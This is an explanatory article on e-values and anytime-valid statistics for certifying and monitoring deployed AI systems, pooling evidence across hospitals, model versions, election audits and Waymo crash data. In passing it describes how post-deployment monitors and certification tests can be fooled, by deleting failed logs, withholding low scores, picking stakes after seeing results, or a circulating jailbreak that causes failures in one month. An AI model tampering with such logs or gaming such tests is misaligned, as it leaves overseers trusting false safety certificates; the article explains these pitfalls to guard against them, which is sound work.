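# Combining e-values across deployment sites, model versions and evidence sources

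## What is an e-value, and how does it record evidence about a deployed AI system?

An e-value is a number that measures how strongly data count against a hypothesis. A value near 1 gives little reason to doubt the hypothesis, and larger values above 1 are stronger evidence against it. Statisticians use e-values because they can check the data repeatedly, stop at any time and combine the results of separate studies, all of which cause problems with the older and better-known p-value. The simplest e-value, the likelihood ratio, goes back about a century, and the mathematician Jean Ville proved the central theorem in 1939, but the word "e-value" is more recent. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025), the textbook on the subject, traces it to a video call in 2020.

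E-values are well suited to deployed AI systems. A chatbot or a diagnostic model produces results continuously, and its operators check the tally of failures whenever they want and act on what they see. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) starts from the problem this creates for ordinary methods, which assume a sample size chosen in advance and lose their guarantees when the data influence when to stop.

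### From a null hypothesis to a score

A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis ("the null"), a statement that the evaluator tries to discredit. Evidence in a test always means evidence against the null, and the evaluator rejects the null if there is enough of it. The evaluator also sets an error level, α, which is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting the null when it is true. A common choice is 5%.

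An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. One can think of it as the payout of a ticket that costs 1. If the null is true, the ticket pays back no more than its price on average, so a payout of 20 is an embarrassment for the null. How great an embarrassment follows from a two-line argument. The outcomes in which the e-value E reaches 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to its expected value, and the other outcomes cannot subtract anything, because E is never negative. Under the null, therefore,

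$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\!\left(E \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[E] \;\le\; 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P\!\left(E \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha .$$

This is Markov's inequality. With α = 5% the threshold 1/α is 20, so an evaluator who rejects only at 20 or above wrongly rejects a true null at most one time in twenty. Ramdas and Wang consider that threshold needlessly strict for a single look at the data. They point instead to a rule of thumb by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, under which a value above 10 counts as strong evidence. But without further knowledge of how E behaves, the 5% guarantee requires a threshold of 20.

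Suppose now that a company runs an AI assistant and wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1% of interactions, where "fail" has some definition that the company fixed beforehand, such as giving a dangerous drug dose. The null is that at least 1% of interactions fail. More exactly, it is that the next interaction has at least a 1% chance of failing, whatever has happened so far. The evaluator starts a score at 1 and picks a number q below 1%, here q = 0.002, as a guess at the true failure rate. Each interaction then multiplies the score by one of two factors:

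- if it is clean, (1 − q)/(1 − 0.01) = 0.998/0.99, or about 1.0081;
- if it failed, q/0.01 = 0.2.

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome if the failure rate is q divided by its probability if the rate is 1%. At a true failure rate of 1%, the expected factor is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1. At higher rates the factor of 0.2 comes up more often, so the expected factor drops, to about 0.992 at a rate of 2% and 0.968 at 5%. The expected factor is therefore at most 1 for every failure rate in the null, so the score is an e-value.

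Clean interactions raise the score slowly. It reaches 19.96 after 372 of them and 20.13 after the 373rd. One failure divides the score by 5, and recovering from that takes 200 clean interactions. An evaluator who had committed to a fixed sample and to giving up at the first failure would have needed only 299 clean interactions for the same 5% level, since 0.99 to the power 299 is just under 0.05. The score requires 74 more because it lets the evaluator continue after a failure.

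The score is valid only if nobody has tampered with the log. If someone deletes one failed interaction, the score is five times too high, and no statistical method can correct the error from the remaining data. Ramdas and Wang make the same point about experimenters who report only their best batch.

### Watching the score as it moves

The p-value helps show what e-values add. It is the probability, if the null is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed, and calculating it requires knowing when the experimenter would have stopped. Ramdas and Wang give the example of eight coin tosses with seven heads. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035, which many scientists would call significant. If the plan was to stop at five heads in a row, the same eight tosses can give a p-value of 0.078, which they would not call significant. If there was no plan,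 there is no correct p-value.

In practice people often have no plan, or do not keep to it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. With an ordinary p-value, someone who keeps checking for long enough will typically reject the null hypothesis even when it is true. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that generate an answer, check it and try again. Each check has a small chance of giving a misleadingly good result, and the chance that at least one does so grows with the number of checks.

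The sequential form of the e-value, called an e-process, avoids this problem. It is a running e-value that stays valid whenever the evaluator chooses to stop, provided the choice uses only information in the filtration for which the e-process was built. Formally, its expected value under the null is at most 1 at every such stopping point. The filtration is the record of what the evaluator knows at each moment and may use in deciding to bet or stop. In the example, it is the log of interactions graded so far. If a manager reads tomorrow's incident reports before deciding whether to close the count today, the decision uses information outside the filtration and the guarantee no longer applies.

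The running score in the example is an e-process because, given the log so far, the next factor has an expected value of at most 1. Each step is at best a fair bet if the null is true, and no rule for leaving the table turns a series of fair or losing bets into a winning one. Ville's inequality makes this precise. If the null is true and E₁, E₂, … is an e-process, then

$$P\!\left(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{ for some } t\right) \;\le\; \alpha .$$

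Markov's inequality applies to a single look at the score, while Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the score ever crosses a threshold, however many times the company looks. In the running example, Ville's bound is close to exact. If the true failure rate is exactly 1% and the company monitors the system forever, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is between 4.96% and 5%, because one clean interaction can take the score above 20 by at most 0.8%.

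The evaluator may reject the null as soon as the score reaches 20, and the rejection stands even if the score later falls. However, the highest score reached so far is not an e-value, because the evaluator picked it with hindsight. Ramdas and colleagues note that it needs a downward adjustment before the evaluator can use it as one. This will matter when combining several scores.

E-processes can also estimate unknown quantities. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, runs one e-process against each candidate value of a model's error rate and reports the values not yet rejected as an interval. It reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer graded samples than the baselines. The saving comes from choosing carefully which samples to grade and estimating results for the rest. The e-processes let the evaluator safely stop once the interval is narrow enough.

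### Stake and power

The choice of q sets the stake, which is how strongly the evaluator bets against the null on the next observation. With q = 0.002, a failure removes four fifths of the score. With q = 0.006, a failure removes only two fifths, but a clean interaction raises the score by less. The evaluator may change the stake between interactions based on past results, but must set it before seeing the next result. Otherwise the score is worthless, because the evaluator could appear to prove that any system is safe. They could pick q = 0.01 for every failure, which leaves the score unchanged, and q = 0 for every clean interaction, which raises it by 1%.

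Validity concerns only what happens when the null is true, so a score that always stays at 1 is valid but useless. Power is how quickly or how often a test rejects a false null. For e-values, it is usually measured by the expected growth of the logarithm of the score. The logarithm is used because the score is a product of factors, and their logarithms add. Over a long run of independent interactions, the average growth per interaction approaches its expected value. The score eventually passes any threshold if that value is positive, and shrinks towards zero if it is negative.

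The table gives the number of interactions after which the expected logarithm of the score reaches that of 20, for two choices of q.

| True failure rate | q = 0.2% | q = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 373 | 743 |
| 0.1% | about 470 | about 850 |
| 0.2% | about 620 | about 1,000 |
| 0.4% | about 1,900 | about 1,500 |
| 0.6% | never: the score shrinks | about 3,200 |

The system in the last row fails in 0.6% of interactions, so it meets the 1% standard, but with q = 0.002 its score tends to fall. The same happens at any true rate above about 0.5%. A low score may therefore mean that the system is unsafe, that the evaluator bet too boldly, or that there are too few data. If the evaluator knew the true rate, the best q would be that rate. Betting everything, with q = 0, makes the score grow fastest when there are no failures, but the first failure reduces it to zero and no later evidence can raise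 it.

Continuous monitoring can reduce the average amount of data a test needs. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held to 5%. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. A sequential test that tracks the likelihood ratio, and stops without rejecting fairness if the ratio falls too low, needs about 139 on average.

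### Why a score of 20 is not a 95% chance of safety

Converting an e-value into a probability that the system is safe requires a starting probability, which the e-value does not supply. A score of 20 therefore does not make the system 95% likely to be safe. The 5% describes how often the procedure would go wrong on systems that do fail too often, not how common such systems are. Suppose a regulator has 100 systems to examine, of which one fails in 0.2% of interactions and 99 fail in exactly 1%. For these two rates, the score is the factor by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a system is the good one. A score of 20 raises those odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. If half the systems had been good, the same score would have given a probability of about 95%.

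### Certification tests and alarm tests

The running example is a certification test. Its null is that the system is unsafe, so a large e-value supports a safety claim. An alarm test has the opposite null, that the system is safe, so a large e-value supports raising an alarm. To build an alarm test for the same assistant, the evaluator uses the null that at most 1% of interactions fail and sets q above 1%, say at 3%. Each failure then triples the score, and each clean interaction multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Three failures among the first 17 interactions are enough to bring the score to 20.

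The error level α means something different in an alarm test than in a certification test. In an alarm test, an α of 5% is the chance of ever raising a false alarm about a safe system, which wastes effort. In a certification test, it is the chance of ever clearing an unsafe system, which may hurt people, so a company might well want a much smaller α there. A silent alarm also doesn't certify that a system is safe. After 50 clean interactions, the alarm score has dropped to 0.36, which may look reassuring, but the certification score has only reached 1.5, so there is hardly any evidence either way.

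Much of the monitoring literature is about alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for clinical AI whose null hypothesis is that performance has dropped by no more than a tolerable amount since deployment. It cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) raises alarms about single runs of an AI agent. A second model, the verifier, rates the run after every step, and the e-process is the likelihood of those ratings in failed runs divided by their likelihood in successful ones. In practice one has to estimate that ratio from past runs, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee then holds only with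 high probability over the sample of past runs.

Certifying a system is harder than raising an alarm, because the claim is that something is absent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a betting process of this kind to certify an uncertainty threshold against failures that testers have not yet seen. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) run an alarm test and a certification test at once. The null hypothesis of the alarm test is that no sizeable group of inputs scores below a target. The null hypothesis of the certification test is that the auditor's way of searching will eventually find such a group, so rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the auditor. When the researchers gave a simulated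 system a weakness on chemistry questions, auditors using a fixed sampling plan often missed it and passed the system. Zhou and colleagues call that result mathematically correct but easy to misread as robustness. Similarly, a score of 20 in the 1% example is evidence only about the kind of interactions in the log and the kind of failure that the graders could recognize.

### Three kinds of pooling

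A single score of this sort needs hundreds of graded interactions, and one source of data often cannot provide them, so evaluators will want to pool evidence. They may pool across sites, as when ten hospitals use the same assistant and each has graded only a hundred interactions. They may pool across versions when the developer replaces the model every few weeks, before any one version's score has accumulated much evidence. Or they may pool different kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke failures) and records from the field.

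Two hospitals that each score 5 have a pooled score of 25 if the evaluator multiplies and 5 if the evaluator averages, and only the 25 passes the threshold. Whether multiplying is valid depends on how the two sets of data are related. Even when it is valid, a pooled score of 25 may show only that at least one of the two hospitals has a safe system.

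## Which claim does a pooled e-value support?

An e-value is evidence against a specific null hypothesis, so it supports the claim that this null is false. With several sites, "the system is safe" could mean at least four things, each with its own null. In the table, K is the number of sites, and a site counts as safe if the assistant fails in fewer than 1% of interactions there, as in the running example.

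| Claim | Null that the evidence must discredit |
|---|---|
| At least one site is safe | Every site is unsafe (the global null) |
| At least r sites are safe | Fewer than r sites are safe (a partial conjunction null) |
| Every site is safe | At least one site is unsafe (the union null) |
| The fleet's average failure rate is below 1% | The average is 1% or more (the fleet-average null) |

If every site is safe, the fleet average is below 1%, and if the fleet average is below 1%, at least one site is safe. Neither implication works in reverse. For example, a fleet of three sites with failure rates of 0%, 0% and 30% has two safe sites but an average failure rate of 10%.

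Suppose three hospitals run the certification test with q = 0.2%. Hospital A finds no failures in about 745 graded interactions and reaches a score of 400. Hospital B finds none in about 486 and reaches 50. Hospital C finds two in 116 and has a score of 0.1. If the hospitals' data are independent, the evaluator may multiply the scores (the next section gives the exact conditions), which gives 2,000. The average is about 150.

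Both numbers are far above 20, and both are valid e-values, but only against the global null that all three hospitals have unsafe systems. If that null were true, the chance of a product as high as 2,000 would be at most 1 in 2,000. The evaluator can therefore be confident that at least one hospital has a safe system, but hospital A's log was already evidence of that. Neither pooled number is a reason to worry less about hospital C, which has an observed failure rate of 1.7%. The average would still be 150 if C's e-value were zero. The product is more sensitive to C, but two further failures there would only lower it to 80.

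### Every site is safe

To support the claim that all three hospitals are safe, the evaluator needs an e-value for the union null. The smallest of the three scores is one. Suppose the union null is true, so that at least one site is unsafe, and let j be such a site. Nobody needs to know which site it is. The minimum can't be larger than site j's score, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(E_1,\dots,E_K)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[E_j] \;\le\; 1 .$$

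The proof uses only two facts: the minimum never exceeds site j's score, and each score is valid for its own site. The hospitals therefore don't have to be independent, and may share patients, staff or a network outage. The minimum stays at or below site j's score at every moment, so the evaluator can watch it continuously, provided that each site's score stays valid when the decision to stop depends on the logs from all sites.

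In the example the minimum is 0.1, which is no evidence at all that every hospital is safe.

Under the minimum rule, strong evidence at one site cannot make up for weak evidence at another. Ten hospitals with no failures would each need 373 clean interactions, or 3,730 in total, where the product would need 373 across all ten. The whole network also has to wait for the slowest site, so a clinic that grades ten interactions a week would delay the result for about 37 weeks. The threshold stays at 20 however many sites there are, but the rule is stricter than it has to be when several sites are unsafe. If two independent sites are unsafe, the chance that both ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 400, although the evaluator was willing to accept 1 in 20.

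*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) applies the minimum rule to automated searches that repeatedly propose changes to an AI model and decide whether each new version should replace the current one. The claim is that the new version is better by a set margin in each of several environments declared beforehand. In the simulation, some changes helped in the development environment but did harm in a second, "audit" environment. A procedure that tested only on development data had a false discovery rate of 62%, meaning that on average about 62% of its adoptions were not improvements in both environments. It was statistically correct about the development environment, the only one it tested. The minimum rule produced no such false adoptions in 5,000 simulated searches. However, a basic version of the rule adopted only 19% of the changes that were better in both environments, compared with 46%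 for the development-only procedure. Allocating the test data better raised the 19% to 25%.

### The same product as an alarm

In an alarm test, the global null is that every site is safe, and rejecting it shows that at least one site is not. An alarm usually needs to show only this, since someone can then investigate.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, study this case using the example of a medical model that reads several kinds of scan. The global null is that the model works as intended on all of them. The standard method compares the highest score with a threshold multiplied by the number of streams, giving 60 for three streams at a 5% error level. The paper shows that the product and the average are valid alternatives.

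Multiplying the sites' scores can make a large difference when a problem is widespread. In the alarm test from the previous section, a failure triples the score and a clean interaction multiplies it by about 0.98. If each of three hospitals sees one failure in its first five interactions, each has a score of about 2.8, which is too low to act on. The product of the three scores is about 21, which is enough to raise the alarm.

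If a company pools its alarms by multiplying and reuses the same code for certification, the result is still a valid e-value. However, it supports the claim that at least one site is safe, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

### At least r of K sites are safe

"All sites" can be too much to ask of a large network, and "at least one" is too little. The claims in between have partial conjunction nulls. If fewer than r of the K sites are safe, then at least K − r + 1 are unsafe. This suggests a merged score, which Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, use to audit elections. Sort the site scores from smallest to largest, E₍₁₎ ≤ E₍₂₎ ≤ …, and multiply the K − r + 1 smallest:

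$$E_{r/K} \;=\; E_{(1)} \times E_{(2)} \times \cdots \times E_{(K-r+1)} .$$

It is valid for much the same reason as the minimum. If the null is true, some group of K − r + 1 sites is entirely unsafe. The product of that group's scores is an e-value when multiplication is allowed, and the product of the K − r + 1 smallest scores cannot exceed it, so that product is also an e-value. The formula gives the ordinary product when r = 1 and the minimum when r = K.

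For two of the three hospitals, the formula gives 0.1 × 50 = 5. That is below 20, even though A and B each passed 20 on their own, because C's low score lowers the product. The evaluator could average the scores instead. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) sets out Benjamini and Heller's recipe for p-values, which is to take the K − r + 1 weakest pieces of evidence and combine them by any rule that is valid for the corresponding global null and never decreases when one of its inputs increases. For e-values, the average is such a rule. The average of 0.1 and 50 is about 25, which rejects the null that fewer than two hospitals are safe. The evaluator has to choose between multiplying and averaging before seeing the scores, because reporting whichever result is higher would break the guarantee.

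Auditing a parliamentary election can take far less data when the claim is weaker. In India's 2014 election the Bharatiya Janata Party reportedly won 282 of 543 seats and needed 272 for a majority. An audit of the majority has to reject the null that the party truly won fewer than 272 of those 282 seats, so its score is the product of the 11 smallest seat scores. Freestone and colleagues simulated such audits on the real vote totals. Certifying all 282 seats took roughly 250 million ballots out of about 282 million, because the audit had to confirm even the closest races. The majority could typically be certified with a few hundred thousand ballots, and it could still be certified after the researchers swapped the winner and the runner-up in the five closest seats, which made five of the reported wins false.

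For a parliament, the natural choice of r is a majority of seats, because a majority decides who governs. It is less obvious how many unsafe hospitals a network should tolerate. Rejecting the null for nine out of ten hospitals also doesn't identify the tenth, and evidence that the other nine are safe is unlikely to reassure its patients.

### The fleet's average failure rate

A regulator concerned with the total number of failures may care more about the average failure rate than about individual sites. Suppose all K hospitals have the same traffic, so the fleet's failure rate is the plain average of their rates p₁, …, p_K. In each round, the evaluator takes one interaction from every hospital and multiplies the score by all K factors, using the same q for each hospital.

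Under the fleet-average null some sites may be safe, and the expected factor there is above 1. The product is valid all the same. At a site with failure rate p, the expected factor is

$$m(p) \;=\; (1-p)\,\frac{1-q}{0.99} \;+\; p\,\frac{q}{0.01},$$

which is a straight line in p, falling as p rises and equal to 1 at p = 1%. If the sites are independent, the expected factor for the whole round is the product of these values. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means states that a product of K nonnegative numbers is at most their average raised to the power K. Because m is a straight line, the average of its values is its value at the average rate p̄. Hence

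$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} m(p_i) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} m(p_i)\right)^{\!K} \;=\; m(\bar p)^K \;\le\; 1 \qquad\text{whenever } \bar p \ge 1\% .$$

The safe sites' gains therefore never outweigh the unsafe sites' losses. The stake may change from round to round, based on past results, as long as it is the same at every site within a round. The evaluator should look at the score only when a round is complete, because stopping after the safe sites have reported but before an unsafe one has would make the bet favorable.

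Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales*, prove a more general result that does not need full independence. The result holds if each factor's expected value, given all the other factors, stays below a fixed bound, and these bounds average at most 1. Their proof uses Maclaurin's inequality, which refines the inequality above.

The argument fails if the stakes differ between sites. For example, if three sites have failure rates of 0, 0 and 3%, the average is exactly 1%, so the null is true. An evaluator might keep q = 0.2% at the first two sites but set q = 1% at the third, which amounts to no stake there because every factor is 1. The two perfect sites then raise the score by about 1.6% each round, and nothing lowers it. The score is certain to pass 20 after 187 rounds, although the test was supposed to reject a true null at most 5% of the time.

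This mistake can arise in practice. An evaluator who tunes each site's stake to that site's record will soon notice the failures at the third site and stop betting there. That would be sensible in a test of that site alone or of the global null. With equal stakes, the same fleet's expected factor is 0.9998 per round, and its score tends to shrink by about 2.4% per round.

### Two remedies for unequal data

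The simplest way to test the fleet average is to draw each interaction at random from the whole fleet's traffic, without scoring sites separately. Each interaction's chance of failure is then the traffic-weighted average, so the single-site score from the previous section works unchanged. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, recommends this as the default when only the average is needed, using confidence intervals that stay valid under continuous monitoring. If the sample over-represents some sites, each observation can be weighted by its site's share of the traffic divided by its share of the sample, although very uneven weights widen the interval. Guaranteeing a result for every site as well takes more data. In a simplified comparison with equally weighted sites, Hait finds that building the average from separate site intervals widens its interval by a factor of at least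 the square root of the number of sites, so with ten sites, reaching the same conclusion takes roughly ten times as much data.

In practice the evaluator may not control the sampling. Each hospital grades what it can, and some grade far more than others. The union-intersection test can be used in such cases. *Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) developed it into its present form for election audits, and an earlier version appears in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018).

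The idea is to consider every way in which the fleet could have an average failure rate of 1%. With three equal sites, the rates could be 1%, 1% and 1%, or 0, 0 and 3%, or 0.5%, 0.5% and 2%, and so on. Call each of these an allocation. The test then has three steps:

1. For a given allocation (a₁, a₂, a₃), score each site against the null that its failure rate is at least its allotted aᵢ.
2. Multiply the three scores, which gives an e-value against the null that every site is at or above its allotted rate.
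3. Repeat this for all allocations and keep the smallest product.

If the fleet average is 1% or more, then in at least one allocation every site's true rate meets or exceeds the rate allocated to it. The product for that allocation is a valid e-value, and the smallest product over all allocations is no larger, so it is valid too. The same argument proves the minimum rule, with sites in place of allocations.

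In the three-hospital example, assume equal traffic and let the stake against an allotted rate aᵢ be q = aᵢ/5, which gives the familiar 0.2% when aᵢ = 1%. A failure then multiplies the score by 0.2 whatever the allocation, and a clean interaction multiplies it by (1 − aᵢ/5)/(1 − aᵢ). The smallest product comes from allotting 0, 0 and 3% to hospitals A, B and C, which puts all the failures at C, the hospital with the least data. No evidence from A or B can count against this allocation, because it sets their failure rates to zero. The score of 0.65 therefore comes only from C's 114 clean interactions and two failures.

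The same three logs give an e-value of 2,000 against the global null and 0.65 against the fleet-average null. Although the average of the three observed failure rates is about 0.6%, which looks safe, C has only 116 interactions. A failure rate of 3% there is plausible and would bring the fleet average to 1% even if the other two rates were zero.

A large volume of clean data doesn't change this if it comes from the wrong places. Suppose the hospitals had graded 300, 300 and 100 interactions and seen no failures. Multiplying all 700 factors, with q = 0.2% throughout, gives 280. The union-intersection score is 11.5, and it would stay at 11.5 even if the first two hospitals each graded another thousand clean interactions. With equal coverage, the union-intersection test needs almost no extra data. It would pass 20 after 125 clean interactions per hospital, or 375 in total, compared with 373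 for a single stream.

Skipping a site ruined the simple product, but the union-intersection test allows it. Suppose a fleet has failure rates of 0, 0 and 2%, an average of 0.67%, which meets the standard. With the fixed stake of aᵢ/5, the score against the equal allocation tends to shrink, because the third site's failures lower it more than the other two sites' results can raise it. Spertus and colleagues warn that when stakes and sampling plans are fixed in advance, some tests will fail to reject a false null no matter how much data arrives. One remedy is to let the stakes depend on the allocation and on past results. Against the equal allocation, the evaluator stops betting on the third site and relies on the first two to raise the score. Against 0, 0 and 3%, the evaluator bets on the third site, where the true rate of 2% is below the allotted 3%. This is safe because the final score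 is the smallest over all allocations, so a site that the evaluator ignores under one allocation still has to provide evidence under another.

There are infinitely many allocations, so finding the smallest product can be hard. Spertus and colleagues report that approximately optimal stakes can require too much computation to be practical. But for some choices of stakes, including the rule q = aᵢ/5, the logarithm of the product is a convex function of the allocation, so standard software can find the minimum for any number of sites.

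### Waymo's pooled and city-level crash rates

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes crash rates for its whole fleet and for separate cities, which show how a pooled figure relates to the figures behind it. These rates are estimates with 95% confidence intervals, not e-values, and the intervals are meant for a fixed amount of data rather than repeated checks as data accumulate.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver while carrying passengers or going to pick them up. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used data from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counted crashes that a person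 would probably have reported to the police. The pooled reduction was 68%.

| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Waymo: crashes with reported injury, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | −82% | −68% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | −87% | not included |

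Both pooled figures describe a fleet average that weights each city by the miles Waymo drove there. San Francisco supplied 30% of the miles in Waymo's data but about 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because they have far more of these crashes per mile there. Much of the 82% reduction therefore comes from San Francisco. For the other four cities together, the reduction works out at about 73%.

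The IIHS figures show a fleet-wide reduction of 68%, even though the crash rate in Austin was slightly above that of human drivers. Austin's sample was too small to be good evidence that the cars were worse there, but the figures can't support a claim that they were better in every city. If each city's result had been an e-value, Austin's would probably have been the lowest, and the minimum across cities would have been weak evidence whatever the other three had shown.

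Waymo's newer data look better on this point, with large reductions in all five cities in its charts. But Waymo leaves out cities where it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. It also distinguishes a lower crash rate from being "safe enough", which it judges through a separate safety case before release.

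## When may e-values be multiplied?

The product of 2,000 for the three hospitals relied on their data being independent. Multiplying e-values that share a cause can produce a score far above 20 even when there is no evidence. The exact condition for multiplying is somewhat weaker than independence, but a deployed AI system can violate it in several ordinary ways.

### From independence to sequential validity

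Suppose hospitals A and B produce the e-values E₁ and E₂, and neither hospital's data carry any information about the other's. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. If both hospitals' nulls are true, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}[E_2] \;\le\; 1 .$$

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a tutorial on choosing an AI model's settings after training, gives this one-line proof for two e-values. The proof extends to any number of them. In betting terms, the evaluator spends the whole payout of the first ticket on the second. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, likewise describe the product as a series of bets that each stake all the current capital.

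Independence is more than the argument needs. The second ticket only has to be fair given how the first one turned out. E-values are sequentially valid if, under the null, each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones:

$$\mathbb{E}[E_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] \;\le\; 1 \qquad\text{for every } k .$$

Let M_k be the product of the first k e-values, with M₀ = 1. When the evaluator comes to the kth e-value, M_{k−1} is already a fixed number, so it can move outside the expectation:

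$$\mathbb{E}[M_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] \;=\; M_{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[E_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] \;\le\; M_{k-1} .$$

The next step does not raise the product on average, whatever has happened so far. Averaging over all possible pasts, one step at a time, gives E[M_K] ≤ E[M_{K−1}] ≤ … ≤ M₀ = 1. The product is also an e-process, so the evaluator may stop after any site. The running score in the 1% example is valid for the same reason, with single interactions in place of sites.

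Vovk and Wang describe laboratories that run experiments in sequence, each ensuring that its e-value is valid given the earlier results. They add that the condition only has to hold in this order, so the first laboratory's e-value need not be valid given the last one's.

The weaker condition is useful because it lets later sites learn from earlier ones. Suppose hospital A has found 4 failures in 1,000 interactions, and hospital B therefore sets q = 0.4%. The two scores are not independent, because B chose q from A's log, but they are sequentially valid, so the evaluator may multiply them. If B's true failure rate is also 0.4%, its expected log score reaches log 20 after about 1,270 interactions, compared with about 1,900 for q = 0.2%. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, found the same advantage in simulations of up to 500 observations with a true mean of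 0.3. Given enough data, scores based on guesses updated from earlier observations did better than scores based on random guesses or a fixed, wrong guess of 0.1.

### Staking everything or only part

When every e-value is at least 1, no rule that is valid for all independent e-values can return more than their product. Vovk and Wang (2020) prove this by contradiction. Suppose a rule combined two e-values of 5 into 30, which is more than their product of 25. Take two independent variables that each equal 5 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. Each has an expected value of 1, so both are e-values. Both equal 5 with probability 1/25, and the rule then returns 30, so its expected value is at least 30/25 = 1.2 and its result is not an e-value. The same construction works for any values of 1 or more, with the kth variable equal to e_k with probability 1/e_k and 0 otherwise.

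Vovk and Wang call this property weak dominance, and Ramdas and Wang stress how weak it is. With many sites, some scores will almost always be below 1, and other rules can then do better. For example, scores of 40 and 0.1 have a product of 4 but an average of 20.05.

One remedy is to stake only a fraction λ of the score on each e-value and hold back the rest. This gives the hedged product:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\big(1-\lambda_k+\lambda_k E_k\big), \qquad 0\le\lambda_k\le 1 .$$

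The evaluator may choose λ_k after seeing the earlier e-values, but not after seeing E_k. Each factor then has an expected value of at most 1 given the past, so the step-by-step proof still applies. Setting every λ_k to 1 gives the ordinary product, and setting one to 0 ignores that site. Each factor is at least 1 − λ_k, so when λ_k is below 1, an e-value near zero at one site cannot reduce the whole product to zero.

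| Site scores | Product | Hedged product, λ = 1/2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 and 0.1 | 4 | 11.3 | 20.05 |
| 400, 50 and 0.1 | 2,000 | about 2,810 | about 150 |
| 400, 50 and 0 | 0 | about 2,560 | 150 |

The running score is itself a hedged product. Betting everything on the next interaction being clean (q = 0) multiplies the score by 1/0.99 if it is clean and by 0 if it fails. Hedging that bet with λ = 0.8 changes the factors to 0.2 + 0.8/0.99 ≈ 1.0081 and 0.2, exactly the factors for q = 0.2%.

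Ramdas and Wang give an example in which staking everything is ruinous even though the null is false. Each e-value is 4 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected value is 2 and the expected product after ten rounds is 1,024. But the actual product is zero unless all ten e-values came up 4, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. With λ = 1/3, each round multiplies the score by 2 or by 2/3, and over a long run it grows by about 15% per round. (The book gives the growth factor as 4/3 per round, but that is the growth over two rounds.)

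An evaluator who doesn't know which λ to use can learn it. Ramdas and Wang suggest starting at 0 and then, at each step, using the λ that would have made the score grow fastest on the earlier e-values, up to a cap such as 1/2. If the e-values behave like independent draws from one distribution, the score eventually grows about as fast as with the best fixed λ below the cap. Evaluators have little reason to look for cleverer formulas, because Vovk and Wang proved in 2022 that for any rule that is valid for all sequentially valid e-values, some hedged product always returns at least as much. The average is also a hedged product, which bets the same amount of money on each e-value instead of the same fraction.

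### What the condition requires in a deployment

For sequential validity, the people running the test must fix each stake before seeing the data it applies to, as with a single score. They must also decide whether to take part before seeing that data. If the evaluator counts a missing report as a factor of 1, a hospital that withholds its score whenever it is below 1 contributes a factor whose expected value can exceed 1. Hospitals therefore have to commit to reporting before they know their results.

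The second requirement, which is easier to miss, is that the null holds given everything seen so far. In the running example, the null is that the next interaction has at least a 1% chance of failing, whatever has happened before. This is stronger than saying that the assistant fails in at least 1% of interactions over the long run. Suppose an assistant never fails in nine months out of ten and fails in 10% of interactions in the tenth, when a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) is circulating. Its long-run failure rate is 1%, but in a month without failures the score passes 20 at the 373rd interaction. If the hospital grades that many interactions in its first month, this assistant has at least a 90% chance of passing the test.

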